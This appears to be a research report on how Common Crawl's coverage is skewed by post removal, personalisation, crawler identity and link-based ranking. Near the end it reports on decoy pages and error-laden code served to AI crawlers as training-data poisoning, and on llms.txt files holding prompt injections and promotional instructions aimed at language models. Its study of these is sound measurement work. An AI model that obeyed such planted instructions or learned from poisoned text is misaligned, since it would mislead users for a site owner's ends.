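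The comparison may make Common Crawl's coverage look more even than it is, because a domain counts as captured however few of its pages the crawl contains. A large forum can belong to the core even if most of its threads appear and disappear without being crawled. The two sets of figures also still differ on the shell's coverage, which the researchers interpret as a sign that some shell domains are much less stable than others. The model uses only addresses, so it cannot show whether abusive or reliable sites are more common in the core.

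### Does abuse disappear faster than other text?

The argument that volatility makes crawls cleaner is that moderators remove abusive posts before crawlers reach them, so abuse makes up a smaller share of the crawl than of what people posted.

When moderators remove comments, they often do so early. *Multilingual Content Moderation* (2023) checked 452,000 Reddit comments a week after posting and again more than two months later. About 93% of the removals found at the second check had already happened by the first. A monthly crawler would miss most of the removed comments.

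But moderators leave most hate speech online, at least on Twitter. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) sampled 540,000 of the 375 million public tweets posted in 24 hours in September 2022, before Elon Musk bought the company. Native speakers labelled the sample according to Twitter's policy on hateful conduct. Five months later, 20.4% of the 706 hateful tweets in the samples for eight languages were no longer online. The figure for violent hate was 20.0%, though it was based on only 60 tweets.

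For a crawl, the removal rate of hateful tweets matters less than how much it differs from the rate for other tweets. Tonneau and colleagues put that difference at 2.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 5.6), which implies that about 18% of other tweets were gone too. A crawler that visited after five months would have found 79.6% of the hateful tweets and about 82.2% of the rest, which gives hate speech a distortion ratio of 0.97 (0.93 to 1.01 across the confidence interval). Results from the detectors discussed earlier differ by far more than that, so comparing toxicity counts would probably not reveal the difference.

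Other kinds of unwanted content disappeared much faster. About 56% of scam tweets and 50% of adult content were gone after five months, giving distortion ratios of about 0.5 and 0.6. The overall rate for adult content is high largely because 72% of the Turkish content disappeared, compared with 30% of the English. Sexual pages make up more than half of the toxic pages in Common Crawl, so the loss of short-lived pages may reduce a crawl's total toxicity while hardly affecting its hate speech.

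The researchers collected each tweet about ten minutes after it was posted, so the Twitter data miss any that automatic filters removed before then. Foerderer, citing a 2018 study by Timoneda, notes that 2% to 2.5% of politically charged tweets disappear within 15 minutes. If hateful tweets are heavily over-represented among these early losses, 0.97 understates the distortion. The removals also include tweets that users deleted themselves, but a crawler misses those too.

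Twitter does not seem to have been unusually lax about removing hateful content. Tonneau and colleagues cite leaked documents indicating that Facebook removed only about 5% of it in 2021.

#### How long removed posts stay online

Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media*, examined posts that five platforms had removed as illegal in 2024. EU law requires platforms to report such decisions to a public database, and the researchers used the reported dates to work out how long each post had been online. They summarised the delays with an exponential curve, in which the share of posts still online after t days is e^(−t/τ) and τ is the average lifetime. For monthly crawls, this gives

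P(online at the next crawl) = (τ/30) × (1 − e^(−30/τ)).

The table combines their lifetimes with the invented crawler from above, which includes 10% of online pages each month.

| Posts removed as illegal | Average days online | Online at next crawl | Captured at least once in 24 crawls |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, all types | 6 | 20% | 2% |
| TikTok, hate speech | 10 | 32% | 3% |
| YouTube, hate speech | 12 | 37% | 4% |
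| Facebook, all types | 31 | 64% | 10% |
| Instagram, all types | 87 | 85% | 23% |
| Snapchat, all types | 136 | 90% | 32% |
| YouTube, all types | 286 | 95% | 50% |
| A post never removed | – | 100% | 92% |

Crawls clearly under-sample removed posts, as the argument assumes, but removal after months reduces a post's chance of being crawled much less than removal after days. Copyright violations account for 92% of the YouTube cases, so that platform's long average is a poor guide to how long abuse stays up; hate speech there lasted 12 days. The exponential curve also underestimates the number of posts that stayed up for a very long time, which makes the averages too short. All these figures describe posts that the platforms eventually removed and classified as illegal, so they cannot be applied to hateful posts in general, most of which stayed up in the Twitter study.

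Some of these removals may not affect a crawler. Truong and colleagues point out that content may be illegal in only some countries. A platform can block it there and still show it elsewhere.

Researchers who study moderation run into the same gap. *The Big Ban Theory* (2026) presents a dataset of posts from before and after moderators' interventions, one of which was a wave of post removals on Reddit in June 2022. The dataset includes the discussion around the removed posts but not the posts themselves, because they were no longer accessible.

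#### What else disappears, and what remains

Much of the text that disappears is harmless, or at least lawful. Truong and colleagues reproduce figures from a policy report by The Future of Free Speech on Facebook and YouTube comments in Germany, France and Sweden. Between 0.5% and 11.5% of comments disappeared, depending on the country and platform, and 87.5% to 99.7% of those were legal. Legal comments can still be abusive, so these figures don't measure how much of the loss was toxic. But moderators and users clearly delete much more than illegal abuse, and each harmless comment they delete offsets some of the cleaning effect of deleting abuse.

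Moderation also differs between communities. *Sub-Standards and Mal-Practices* (2023) compared Reddit comments beneath links to reliable and unreliable news sites. In a forum about cycling, moderators removed 19.35% of the comments beneath unreliable links and 2.01% of those beneath reliable ones. In a forum about BitChute, a video site known for conspiracy theories, they removed 0.50% of the comments beneath unreliable links. A crawler that arrived after these removals would therefore find a larger share of the original comments beneath unreliable links in the BitChute forum than in the cycling forum. Such removals may leave the surviving low-quality discussion concentrated in communities that tolerate it.

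These comments are about news links, so they don't show how long misinformation sites themselves stay online. A site whose owner wants to spread a false story has no moderator to take the story down. Like an honest blog, the site may still disappear when the owner stops paying for the domain.

Removing posts can change the kind of hate that stays online as well as the amount. *Malicious earworms and useful memes* (2025) followed far-right TikTok posts collected in August 2024. By December, 53% of 38 posts with explicit hate speech in their text were still online, compared with 75% of 65 posts that disguised it as an ambiguous meme. The samples are small, but a December crawl would have found a higher proportion of disguised posts than an August one. Keyword filters applied after the crawl are poorly suited to catching these posts.

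### How removed text survives in archives

Some collectors save comments before moderators remove them. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* describes how researchers captured Reddit comments continuously as users posted them, identified the ones that moderators later removed, and looked up their original text. They recovered 4.6 million removed comments from ten months in 2016 and 2017. *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (2020) documents a large public archive that records when each comment was posted and when the archive collected it, so anyone using the archive can calculate the delay. A developer who trains a model on such an archive may include abuse that a monthly crawl would have missed. Removed abuse can also enter training data if someone republishes a deleted thread on an ordinary web page and a crawler finds the copy.

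Common Crawl's own older archives are another source, because it does not discard a capture when the page later changes or disappears. Its statistics cover monthly archives back to 2013. If the crawler reached an abusive page in 2016 and the host deleted it in 2017, the 2016 archive still has the text. A developer who combines many years of crawls can still get the text of any page that stayed up until its first capture. Slow moderation therefore does little to clean the corpus, even if it eventually removes every offending page from the live web.

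Link rot can reverse the direction of the bias if we compare the corpus with today's web. Old crawls still include pages that disappeared between 2013 and 2023, so an archive built from those crawls overrepresents content that has since vanished, including posts from closed forums. We therefore need to specify whether we are comparing the corpus with everything people published over the period or only with what remains online now.

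Persistent pages gain more weight because crawls can capture them repeatedly. In the 10% example, the expected number of captures over 24 months is 2.4 for a permanent page and 0.001 for an eight-hour post. Counting copies raises the permanent page's advantage from about 830-fold to more than 2,000-fold. Common Crawl limits this effect by waiting longer to revisit unchanged pages, and developers usually remove duplicates before training. However, persistence has no fixed relation to safety, since both an encyclopedia article and a racist essay on an unmoderated site can accumulate copies for years.

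## How the same address shows a crawler something different from what a reader sees

A page that stays online for years can still reach a crawler and a reader in different forms. Personalisation can give two visitors different text from the same address at the same moment, whereas volatility changes what the same visitor receives at different times. Personalisation also differs from refusal, where the visitor gets no content, but the two can be hard to tell apart. For example, a server may return a login form with an ordinary success code, and a crawler will store the form as if it were the article.

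An essay about a chatbot's dangerous advice would probably look the same to everyone who opened it, but the comments below it, the list of recommended posts and the language of the menus might depend on the visitor.

In *Challenges in archiving the personalized web*, Le Merrer, Penzo and colleagues (2024) distinguish coarse personalisation, such as choosing a menu language from the visitor's apparent country, from fine-grained personalisation, which predicts what a person will like from their past behaviour. They tested the fine-grained kind on YouTube with automated viewers. For viewers that picked random videos from the homepage, about 3% of recommendations were children's videos. For viewers that watched only children's videos, most recommendations became children's videos, with the mix shifting within three videos and settling after the fifth. A crawler that keeps no history between visits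 gets the version shown to new visitors.

### What a server can respond to

| What a server can respond to | A possible effect | What CCBot presents |
|---|---|---|
| Location, inferred from the IP address | A regional edition, or a block | A data centre in Northern Virginia |
| Preferred language | The English version of a multilingual site | US English first, then other English |
| Declared software | A page meant only for crawlers | The name CCBot/2.0 and contact details |
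| Cookies from earlier visits | Personal recommendations | None |
| Login | A members' forum | None |
| Ability to run scripts | Comments that load after the article | None |

Common Crawl has documented most of this. Its engineer, Sebastian Nagel, told the mailing-list user david r (2021), in *Geographical location of the crawler*, that the crawler does run from Northern Virginia and may receive different content than it would elsewhere. Nagel's lecture slides, *Common Crawl* (2023), give the language setting and state that the crawler doesn't use residential proxies, which would make its requests seem to come from someone's home. These settings seem not to have changed, since *REQUEST DETAILS* (2026), a log of one CCBot visit in July 2026, records the same language setting and an American address. The address is in the range that Common Crawl publishes so that site owners can verify CCBot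 visits.

In *Inquiry Regarding Web Crawling Practices and Access Permissions*, a mailing-list thread started by Nayak (2025), Common Crawl's Greg Lindahl wrote that the crawler never sends cookies or tries to log in. According to Search Engine Journal, it also never runs JavaScript, the language of most web page scripts.

Nagel's slides list the crawler's language setting and location among the reasons English may be over-represented in the archive. A multilingual site may show English first or redirect the crawler to its English section. CCBot could therefore collect a health agency's English advice on vaccines but miss the Turkish version, unless the Turkish page has its own address and the crawler finds it.

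Nagel expects distance to matter too, even when the text is the same for everyone, because the crawler is likely to favour nearby sites that respond quickly. Pages from .com addresses took about 1.0 seconds to fetch on average, compared with 1.9 seconds for Iranian addresses and 2.0 for Vietnamese ones.

It is unclear how much English these settings add. Nagel put the English share at 46.6% of pages in 2022, and *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit* (Burns, 2026) puts it at about 41% of a recent crawl. The crawler sent the same language setting in 2023 and 2026, so that setting can't explain the fall. Isolating its effect would require fetching the same addresses twice with different settings, which nobody seems to have done for a whole crawl.

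### Search results vary more than ordinary pages

Foerderer measured how much such details matter on a video-sharing platform similar to YouTube. His baseline scraper presented itself as the Chrome browser, set to English, with an IP address in Los Angeles. Five other scrapers each differed from it in one respect. All the scrapers entered the same six popular search terms, including "music" and "gaming", at the same time, so that changes in the platform's content over time would not affect the comparison.

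A scraper that presented itself as Safari received 70.3% of the videos that the baseline received. The overlap was 73.7% with the language set to Spanish, and ranged from 61.8% to 69.2% with IP addresses in New York, Houston and Miami. The videos shown to the Safari and Miami scrapers were also shorter and had fewer views on average.

Foerderer does not report running two identical scrapers side by side, so some of the difference may have causes other than the profiles. A platform might shuffle its results or test new rankings on random visitors. If two identical scrapers had overlapped by 85%, only about half of the gap after the browser change would be due to the browser.

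Evidence from search results also overstates the problem for ordinary pages. A results page shows a few items from a large catalogue, so a slight change in ranking can replace many of them, while a news article or an encyclopedia entry usually has one main text. A video that drops out of the results still has its own address, and a crawler may reach it through another link. Crawlers mostly follow links rather than type queries, and some sites ask them not to visit search pages. Nagel's slides reproduce such a request from the German newspaper *Die Zeit*. Personalised lists of recommended pages can still affect an ordinary crawl, because they supply some of the links that the crawler follows.

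The proxy vendor WonderProxy tested whether ordinary sites return different languages on request, which is one kind of personalisation. It queried 9,515 sites from an old list of the 10,000 most popular, and only 687 (7.2%) did so. Of those, 131 had "google" in their address. The test could not detect sites that respond to location or login, so at least 7.2% of the sites personalise in some way, but that figure is far below what Foerderer's search results would suggest.

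### What people saw and what a scraper fetched

The most direct comparison for ordinary pages is *Beyond time delays* (Ulloa, Mangold and colleagues, 2024), a German study of 34,108 visits to news articles by 412 people who had installed a browser extension. The extension saved each page as it appeared to the reader. After the reader left, a server requested the same address with one of two common scraping programs, neither of which ran scripts.

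The researchers stripped menus and advertisements from both versions and counted the single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other. They then divided by the length of the longer text:

distance = edits / length of the longer text.

A distance of 0 means the texts are identical, and 1 means nothing matches. The average distance was 0.338 in the first round of data collection, in summer 2023, and 0.454 in the second, that autumn. Most distances were close to 0 or 1, so the scraper usually got either the article or something else entirely, and the averages don't describe a typical article.

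Some of the discrepancy comes from sites blocking scrapers rather than personalising pages. Between the two rounds, the news site *Der Spiegel* began blocking one of the scraping programs. The average distance was still larger in the second round after the researchers accounted for this, and they suspect that other sites reacted to the growing number of requests.

For part of the second round, they scraped the same addresses again after 30, 60 and 90 days. The average distance rose from 46.6% with no delay to 53.1% after 90 days, with most of the rise in the first month. For these articles, the initial difference between what a reader and a scraper saw was about seven times as large as the increase over three months. Delay would probably matter more for forum posts, since news articles seldom change or disappear after publication.

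To find the cause, the researchers inspected 100 articles for which an automatic topic classifier had given very different results on the two versions. In 84 of them, the page required the visitor to do something, most often log in or pay. The scraper had stored the request for payment instead of the article, and words such as "username" and "password" had apparently led the classifier to label some of these pages as technology. With a moderately strict classifier, the scraped collection contained 31% more technology articles than people had read. A personalised page can therefore distort a corpus both by leaving out the article and by adding the text that replaced it.

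The losses also varied by type of publisher. Commercial broadcasters and hyperpartisan sites had the smallest discrepancies, while the traditional press more often put its articles behind paywalls. Ulloa and colleagues suggest this is because broadcasters depend on advertising and hyperpartisan sites want to reach as many people as possible. If a hypothetical scraper obtained 90% of hyperpartisan articles and 60% of newspaper articles, the ratio of hyperpartisan to newspaper articles would be 1.5 times as high in the corpus as among the articles people opened. This would bias the corpus against reliable reporting to the extent that the traditional press is more reliable than hyperpartisan sites.

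These figures don't apply directly to Common Crawl. They count visits rather than pages, so they reflect the news people read, and a single site, msn.com, accounts for 31% of the visits. One of the scraping programs also sent the signatures of ordinary browsers, while Common Crawl's CCBot gives its own name, so sites may block it more often.

A crawler can even receive more than a reader does. Lindahl wrote that some paywalls don't block a visitor that doesn't run JavaScript. In these cases, the server sends everyone the full article and relies on a script to hide it. This may reconcile two accounts from November 2025. *The Atlantic*, as quoted in Slashdot's *Common Crawl Criticized for 'Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers'*, reported that Common Crawl's crawler is immune to some paywall mechanisms. Common Crawl replied in *Setting the Record Straight* (2025) that it does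 not go behind paywalls or use any method designed to evade restrictions. A crawler that stores what the server sends would fit both descriptions. The scrapers in the German study did not run scripts either, so they should also have received the full text from such sites, but the discrepancies were still large.

### Whether one location is enough

Common Crawl's *Is one vantage point enough?* (2026) describes a test of how much the internet differs from place to place. Machines in Amsterdam, New York, San Francisco, Singapore and Santa Clara tried to connect to the million most central hosts in Common Crawl's link data. The test was mainly meant to measure how many hosts support IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, and used the older system as a check. It recorded whether each host answered but did not compare the text on the hosts' pages.

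The overall rate of IPv6 support differed by only a few tenths of a percentage point across the five locations. But 5,530 hosts, about 0.6% of the total, responded to some locations and not others. One of them was the website of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information, a major source of biomedical literature. It responded to four locations but not to New York, probably because a firewall blocked that data centre. The main site of the US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, refused requests from all five locations, although two related hosts on the same platform responded. The site probably blocks data centres in general, according to the report.

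A loss of 0.6% would hardly change a crawl's overall composition, but it could matter for a rare type of text if a few large hosts hold most of it. None of the five machines was in Northern Virginia, so the results do not show which hosts CCBot itself can reach. They also do not show which hosts respond to every location but with different text.

### Why more pages do not average the bias out

More pages can't correct the bias from personalisation, because CCBot presents the same profile with every request.

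To see why, divide readers into groups that receive different versions of a site. Let w(k) be the share of readers in group k, and m(k) the share of some type of content in the text that this group receives. Across all readers, the content's share is

M = Σ w(k) m(k), where the sum runs over all groups.

A crawler that always looks like a member of group 1 measures m(1), so its bias is m(1) − M, regardless of how many pages it crawls.

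On a hypothetical site, half the readers log in. Hostile discussion makes up 3% of the text they receive and 1% of what everyone else receives, so its share across all readers is 2%. A crawler without an account will find about 1%, a distortion ratio of 0.5 against the web as people read it. If it takes a random sample of 10,000 pages, the typical chance error is about 0.1 percentage points. With a million pages, the chance error shrinks to 0.01 points, but the estimate is still half the true figure.

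Repeated crawls help capture short-lived posts, but even 24 monthly crawls will miss text that a server never sends to CCBot.

To see more versions of a page, Foerderer advises researchers to rotate their scrapers' browser signatures and IP addresses. Common Crawl can't do much of this because it has promised to identify itself and not to evade restrictions, but it could openly crawl from several countries or request pages in several languages. No crawler could collect every version of a heavily personalised site. Le Merrer and colleagues calculate that if a platform has 100 items and bases its recommendations on the last two a visitor viewed, recording it completely would take 10,000 visits. If the recommendations depended on the last five, it would take 10 billion.

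### Age checks, regional blocks, logins and comments

What CCBot stores from a site with an age check depends on how the site implements the check. If the server sends the whole page and a script covers it with a question, CCBot, which doesn't run scripts, stores the page. If the server first requires a cookie or proof of age, CCBot stores only the question. If a site checks only visitors from certain places, CCBot presumably gets the version served to visitors from Virginia. Since most toxic pages in Common Crawl are sexual, server-side checks could lower the archive's total toxicity without much effect on hate speech. No published study seems to have measured how much text these checks keep out.

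Regional blocking can give a crawler more or less harmful text than a reader in another country sees. A crawler in Virginia can still collect an illegal post that a platform hides only from visitors in Germany, but it misses everything on a site that turns away American visitors. Common Crawl's five-location test comes closest to measuring this, but it counted the hosts that responded, not the posts they withheld. Nobody appears to have compared the safety-relevant text that the same addresses return in different countries.

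Logins keep CCBot out of members' forums, private groups and much of what social networks show their users. Nagel's slides note that significant parts of the web, such as social media, are missing from the archive, but attribute this to robots.txt rules. The absence of logged-in discussion is not a bias relative to the web as published, which includes only public pages. But people spend much of their reading time behind logins, so the gap may be very large relative to the web as read.

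It is less clear whether this gap helps or harms safety, because a group that organises harassment and a group that supports its victims may both require an account. Ulloa and colleagues measured the effect of logins and paywalls on news, but no one has done the same for discussion or measured how these barriers change the share of abuse or careful advice in a corpus.

A crawler can also fetch an article without the comments beneath it. Some sites include the comments in the page the server sends, so CCBot stores them, although text extraction may drop them later. Other sites load the comments separately with a script, which CCBot does not run, so it gets only the article. *Anti-AI in the Wild* documents the same mechanism on a different kind of site, which assembled its text in the visitor's browser, so Common Crawl stored the page without the text.

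Missing comments probably make a crawl less toxic, because comment sections can be quarrelsome. The crawl also loses comments from readers who point out that an article is wrong. The size of either effect is unknown, because no study has counted the comments that Common Crawl misses in this way. The German comparison of news articles can't provide that count, since it left out pages that consist only of comments.

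### Text meant for machines

Some text reaches crawlers but hardly any human readers. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, is easy to single out because its requests include its name and Common Crawl publishes its IP addresses. Site owners who object to AI training can use such information to serve crawlers decoys. Some decoys are endless series of linked, generated pages that waste a crawler's time. Others contain plausible text or computer code with deliberate errors.

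Serving decoy pages to crawlers is one of the few forms of personalisation whose effect on a corpus researchers have measured directly. *Anti-AI in the Wild* identified eight public addresses that Reddit users had described as serving decoys, then searched for them in the six Common Crawl archives from January to June 2026. The archives contained generated text from three of the eight, in 704 captures with 564 distinct documents. The archives hold roughly 13 billion pages in total, so these captures amount to about one page in 18 million. The researchers also found one decoy page, captured in early 2025, in the filtered corpus FineWeb.

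The true number is probably higher, because the search covered only addresses that people had disclosed. But the developers of the decoy tools ran all three captured sites, and the one independent copy of the error-writing service in the sample had no record in Common Crawl, so the results do not show that decoys on ordinary websites often reach the archive. A low count is only partly reassuring, because a deliberate attack on a model may need very few documents.

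Other text openly addresses AI systems. Since 2024, some sites have published a file called llms.txt, meant to give language models a short guide to the site's most useful pages. Anyone can open the file, but few readers would have a reason to. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) examined 584,107 of these files. About 68% came from templates, and the website builder Wix alone had generated 41%. Another 2.5% were advertisements for domain names for sale.

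Attempts to influence a model's behaviour were much rarer. The analysis found mild steering, such as a request to focus on certain pages, in 3,793 files, or 0.6%. Another 102 files contained promotional instructions, such as to always recommend the company's product. Ten files appeared to contain prompt injections, which are commands meant to override a model's existing instructions. Staff read all ten and found that only four were genuine. One was a command to behave like a dog, and another was a security researcher's labelled test. The other six included a blog that explains how language models work.

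The search relied on lists of phrases, so it may have missed attempts with unusual wording. The files are more common in the July archive than they would be in an ordinary crawl, because Common Crawl deliberately requested them from millions of hosts. The analysis covers only the archive and does not measure how many of the files survive filtering into a training corpus.

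## Which sites a crawler finds by following links

Deletion and personalisation affect pages that a crawler tries to visit. Many other pages never enter a crawl because the crawler doesn't find their addresses or ranks them too low to fetch, both of which depend largely on links between sites.

### Discovery without a list

No complete list of web pages exists. Some national registries can list the domains under their country code, but not the pages on them. Site owners often have reasons not to list their own pages. Foerderer mentions shops that show only part of their catalogue, to keep rivals from copying it or to avoid giving customers too much choice.

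A crawler that follows links misses any page that no fetched page links to, unless a sitemap lists it. But sitemaps do little to help crawlers find obscure sites. In the mailing-list thread that Behrendt started, Greg Lindahl wrote that Common Crawl takes URLs from sitemaps only for domains it considers important, and it judges importance by links.

A crawler is also more likely to find pages with many incoming links than pages with few. Foerderer points out that this matters most when the crawler stops before it has followed every link. Common Crawl's size limit causes every one of its crawls to stop early in this way.

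Foerderer tested link-following in an online shop that sells several hundred computer games. The owner gave him the shop's full data as of 1 June 2023, so he knew every racing game it sold. One scraper started from the best-selling racing game and followed the shop's recommendations of similar games. It missed 77.4% of the racing games. Another searched the shop for "racing" and missed 46.0%. The games each scraper found had higher user ratings and more reviews than the shop's racing games as a whole.

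Since the first scraper found 22.6% of the games, it could over-represent any type of game by a factor of at most 4.4 (1/0.226). For the keyword search, the limit is about 1.9. A web crawler would probably do better than the first scraper, because it starts from billions of addresses instead of one and doesn't depend on recommendations that shops choose to sell games. But it should still tend to find popular items first, since popular pages usually have more links pointing to them.

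Estimates of a crawler's coverage can hide how many pages it misses. Paris and colleagues estimated 46% coverage for German university sites, but their total excludes pages without incoming links, which the crawl also missed.

### How links set a site's priority

Common Crawl ranks addresses mainly by harmonic centrality. It crawls higher-scoring sites more often, according to *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data* (Burns, 2026). Each release of its link data covers 94 to 163 million domains. A monthly crawl covers only about 40 million hosts, so it misses more than half of those domains, although some of them have nothing worth collecting.

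The harmonic centrality of a site x is

H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x), where the sum runs over all other sites y.

Here d(y, x) is the smallest number of links it takes to get from site y to site x. A site that links directly to x adds 1 to the score, a site two links away adds 1/2, and a site with no route to x adds nothing.

An older measure, closeness, adds up the distances and takes the reciprocal of the total. *In-Core Computation of Geometric Centralities with HyperBall* (2013) explains that closeness breaks down when some sites cannot reach x, because their distance is infinite. Harmonic centrality avoids this by taking the reciprocal of each distance before adding. In *Axioms for Centrality*, Boldi and Vigna (2013) proposed simple properties that any such measure should have, and only harmonic centrality satisfied all of them.

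Suppose the web has only four sites. An encyclopedia and a news site link to each other. The blog with the essay about the chatbot's dangerous advice links to the news site, and a small forum links to the blog. Each row of the table shows what the other sites contribute to one site's score.

| Site | From encyclopedia | From news site | From blog | From forum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | – | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1.83 |
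| News site | 1 | – | 1 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| Blog | 0 | 0 | – | 1 | 1 |
| Forum | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

The forum scores zero because no other site links to it, though its own links lead to every other site. If the news site reported on the essay and linked to it, the blog's score would rise from 1 to 2.5, the same as the news site's, while the forum's would stay at zero.

The formula on Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* uses the distance from the site to all others, rather than from all others to the site. Read literally, it would give the forum 1.83 and the encyclopedia 1. Common Crawl's *Web Graph Statistics Gets a Proper Upgrade* (2026) describes the score as how reachable a site is from all others, which agrees with Boldi and Vigna.

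On the real web, one link from a central site can outweigh thousands from obscure ones. In Common Crawl's domain graph for August to October 2017, 31 million domains, a third of the total, could all reach one another by following links. Suppose each of them is three links from the same central site and none can yet reach the blog. A link from the central site would put the blog four links from all of them and add about 7.8 million to its score (31 million × 1/4). A spammer who set up 1,000 new sites linking to the blog would add only 1,000.

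Common Crawl considers harmonic centrality harder to manipulate than PageRank, the measure that Google's founders devised. A site's PageRank corresponds to the share of time that someone clicking links at random would spend there. PageRank gives each site a share of the scores of the sites that link to it, so groups of spam sites can inflate one another's scores.

Neither score depends on why a link exists. Common Crawl's graph includes links to fonts, images and code, so a company that supplies fonts to many websites can rank very high. A link from a newspaper page raises a racist forum's score by the same amount whether the page condemns the forum or praises it.

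Priority also depends on settings that Common Crawl chooses. Paris and colleagues list limits on pages per host, minimum centrality scores and rules for deleting old addresses. The per-host limits partly offset the advantage of central sites, because a very large site can rank near the top and still have most of its pages left out.

### Whether central sites have more useful text

Ostendorff used the crawl of February and March 2024 to test how well harmonic centrality finds good training data, which it was not designed to do. He extracted the text from a random 0.25% of the crawl's archive files and kept only hosts with at least three documents, which left 3.01 million documents from 532,628 hosts. He scored the documents with ten classifiers that developers use to select training text. Six predict how useful a document will be for training, and four detect a topic (science, education, technology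 or medicine).

Ostendorff uses "quality" to mean this predicted usefulness, which is a proxy for how well a model trained on the text would do on benchmarks. It does not measure safety, so a clear laboratory protocol for a dangerous pathogen could score well, while a rambling forum thread in which people describe being harmed by a chatbot could score badly.

Ostendorff simulated crawls that could fetch only 10% of the pages. Crawls that took hosts in order of harmonic centrality collected 0.7 to 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages as crawls that took them in random order, depending on the classifier. An ideal ordering, based on each host's actual share of high-scoring pages, collected 4.0 to 8.0 times as many. Central hosts contain both high-scoring and low-scoring pages, so a host's rank is a poor predictor of any particular page's score.

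He also looked at how many pages to take from each host. Between 43% and 62% of the variation in scores was between hosts rather than within them, so a few pages from a host give a fair idea of the rest of it. He therefore proposes that a crawler fetch three pages from each host, score them, and then crawl the best-scoring hosts in full. In simulations with small budgets, this collected up to 7.8 times as many high-scoring pages per fetch as crawling every host to the same depth. The ratio fell to 1.7 as the budget grew. Crawling the most central hosts in full was hardly better than treating all hosts alike.

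For each of 5.65 million hosts, Ostendorff compared the share of the host's known URLs that Common Crawl had fetched with the share of the fetched pages that passed a strict quality filter. The rank correlation was −0.08, which is close to no relationship, and it was between −0.06 and −0.15 in each of six crawls from 2021 to 2024. The median share of pages passing the filter was about 20% on the hosts that Common Crawl had crawled least and 4% on the majority, which it had crawled almost completely.

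Ostendorff estimates that the 2024 crawl left out 58 million high-quality pages whose addresses Common Crawl already had. The estimate depends on the unfetched pages on a host being as good as the fetched ones, which nobody has checked. He does not consider the omission a fault, because Common Crawl set out to sample the web broadly, not to serve language models.

#### Models trained on different parts of the link graph

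Unlike Ostendorff, two other groups trained models. In *CRAW4LLM*, Yu, Liu and Xiong (2025) simulated crawls of 900 million English pages from a commercial search engine's index. They trained a small model on the 20 million pages each crawl collected and tested it on 23 tasks. They compared it with a model trained on pages that a quality classifier had selected from all 900 million. Crawling the pages with the most incoming links first gave 69.5% of that model's performance, and crawling at random gave 78.1%. A crawler that used the classifier's scores to decide which links to follow reached 95.3%. They estimated by extrapolation that it needed only 21% as many pages as the crawler that prioritized incoming links would need to match it.

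These results do not apply directly to Common Crawl, because counting incoming links is cruder than harmonic centrality. They also rely on DCLM's classifier. In Ostendorff's study, that classifier disagreed with most of the others and was the only one for which centrality did worse than random order. Still, neither study found link rankings to be a good guide to useful training text.

The most obscure sites are not necessarily the best source of training data. *Hubs or Fringes* (Badoni, Chen and Wang, 2026) divided an existing corpus by each host's position in Common Crawl's link graph. Its main measure, betweenness, is how often a host lies on the shortest route between two others. Models with 1.4 billion parameters averaged 39.8% on 23 tasks after training on randomly selected documents, and 41.4% when half of the documents came from central hosts and half from peripheral ones. Selecting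 documents by a measure closely related to PageRank gave 39.6%, no better than random.

Documents from central and peripheral hosts helped with different tasks. Those from peripheral hosts, which included a sex-education workshop and a small site with health advice for travellers, raised scores on science and factual knowledge from 34.2% to 35.4%, while those from central hosts lowered them slightly, to 33.9%. These differences are small, and with models of about 400 million parameters the best mixture gained only 0.1 points over random selection. But they suggest that a crawl that covers peripheral sites poorly loses some specialised knowledge. That knowledge could include both hazardous information and information that helps a model give safe advice, and the tasks did not distinguish between the two.

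### What this means for safety-relevant text

For most kinds of safety-relevant content, nobody appears to have measured how much is on central sites and how much is on peripheral ones, so the direction of the bias must mostly be inferred.

The evidence is strongest for reliable reporting and scientific writing. Ostendorff found that the high-quality pages missing from the 2024 crawl came disproportionately from national and regional news publishers and from scholarly repositories. Sites under .uk accounted for 23% of the missing pages but only 6.1% of the hosts. He could categorize only about a fifth of the missing pages, so the true mixture may differ. If the pattern holds, crawls under-represent established news and research. Paywalls, which kept newspaper articles from scrapers in the German study, also reduce the amount of news that crawls collect. Encyclopedias and dictionaries are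 an exception, because Common Crawl covers the major ones well.

Ostendorff's topic classifiers provide indirect evidence about hazardous knowledge. Among English-language hosts, those that scored higher for science tended to be more central (a rank correlation of 0.20), and the correlation for medicine was 0.11. Across all languages, both correlations were close to zero. A crawler that favours central hosts may therefore slightly raise the share of English scientific text. The classifiers do not separate out dangerous biology, so this finding applies only to science in general.

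Link-based scoring could either increase or reduce the hate speech in a crawl. Respectable sites may avoid linking to a small racist website, which would keep its score low. But a racist group that posts on a large, open blogging platform benefits from the platform's links, and links from press articles condemning the group also raise its score. The amount of hate speech in a crawl may therefore depend more on where people publish it than on how much of it exists.

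Writing about AI is spread over news sites, company websites, research archives, discussion forums and personal blogs. Link rankings should favour the better-known of these, so a crawl may include a larger share of newspaper articles about AI risk than of long technical discussions on specialist forums. Comparing the ranks of the main AI safety websites would help test this. Common Crawl's lookup tool covers only domains that have reached the top 1,000 in at least one release. Common Crawl also publishes complete rankings, in files of several gigabytes each, but nobody seems to have used them for this comparison.

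#### Content that sits together

Specialist writing is often concentrated on a few sites, so whether a crawl includes it depends more on chance. Suppose there are 200 pages about a rare failure of AI systems, each with a 10% chance of being included. If the pages are on 200 unrelated sites, the crawl will include about 20 of them and almost certainly at least one. If they are all on one forum that the crawler either fetches in full or skips, the expected number is still 20, but there is a 90% chance that the crawl includes none.

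Links between similar pages may strengthen this effect. Yu and colleagues found that pages with high quality scores tend to link to other high-scoring pages. If pages on a specialist subject also tend to link to one another, a crawler will soon find many of them once it finds one, but will miss nearly all of them if it never reaches the group. Yu and colleagues measured this only for quality scores, but a similar pattern is plausible for a community of AI safety researchers or a network of extremist sites.

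#### Crawling by quality score

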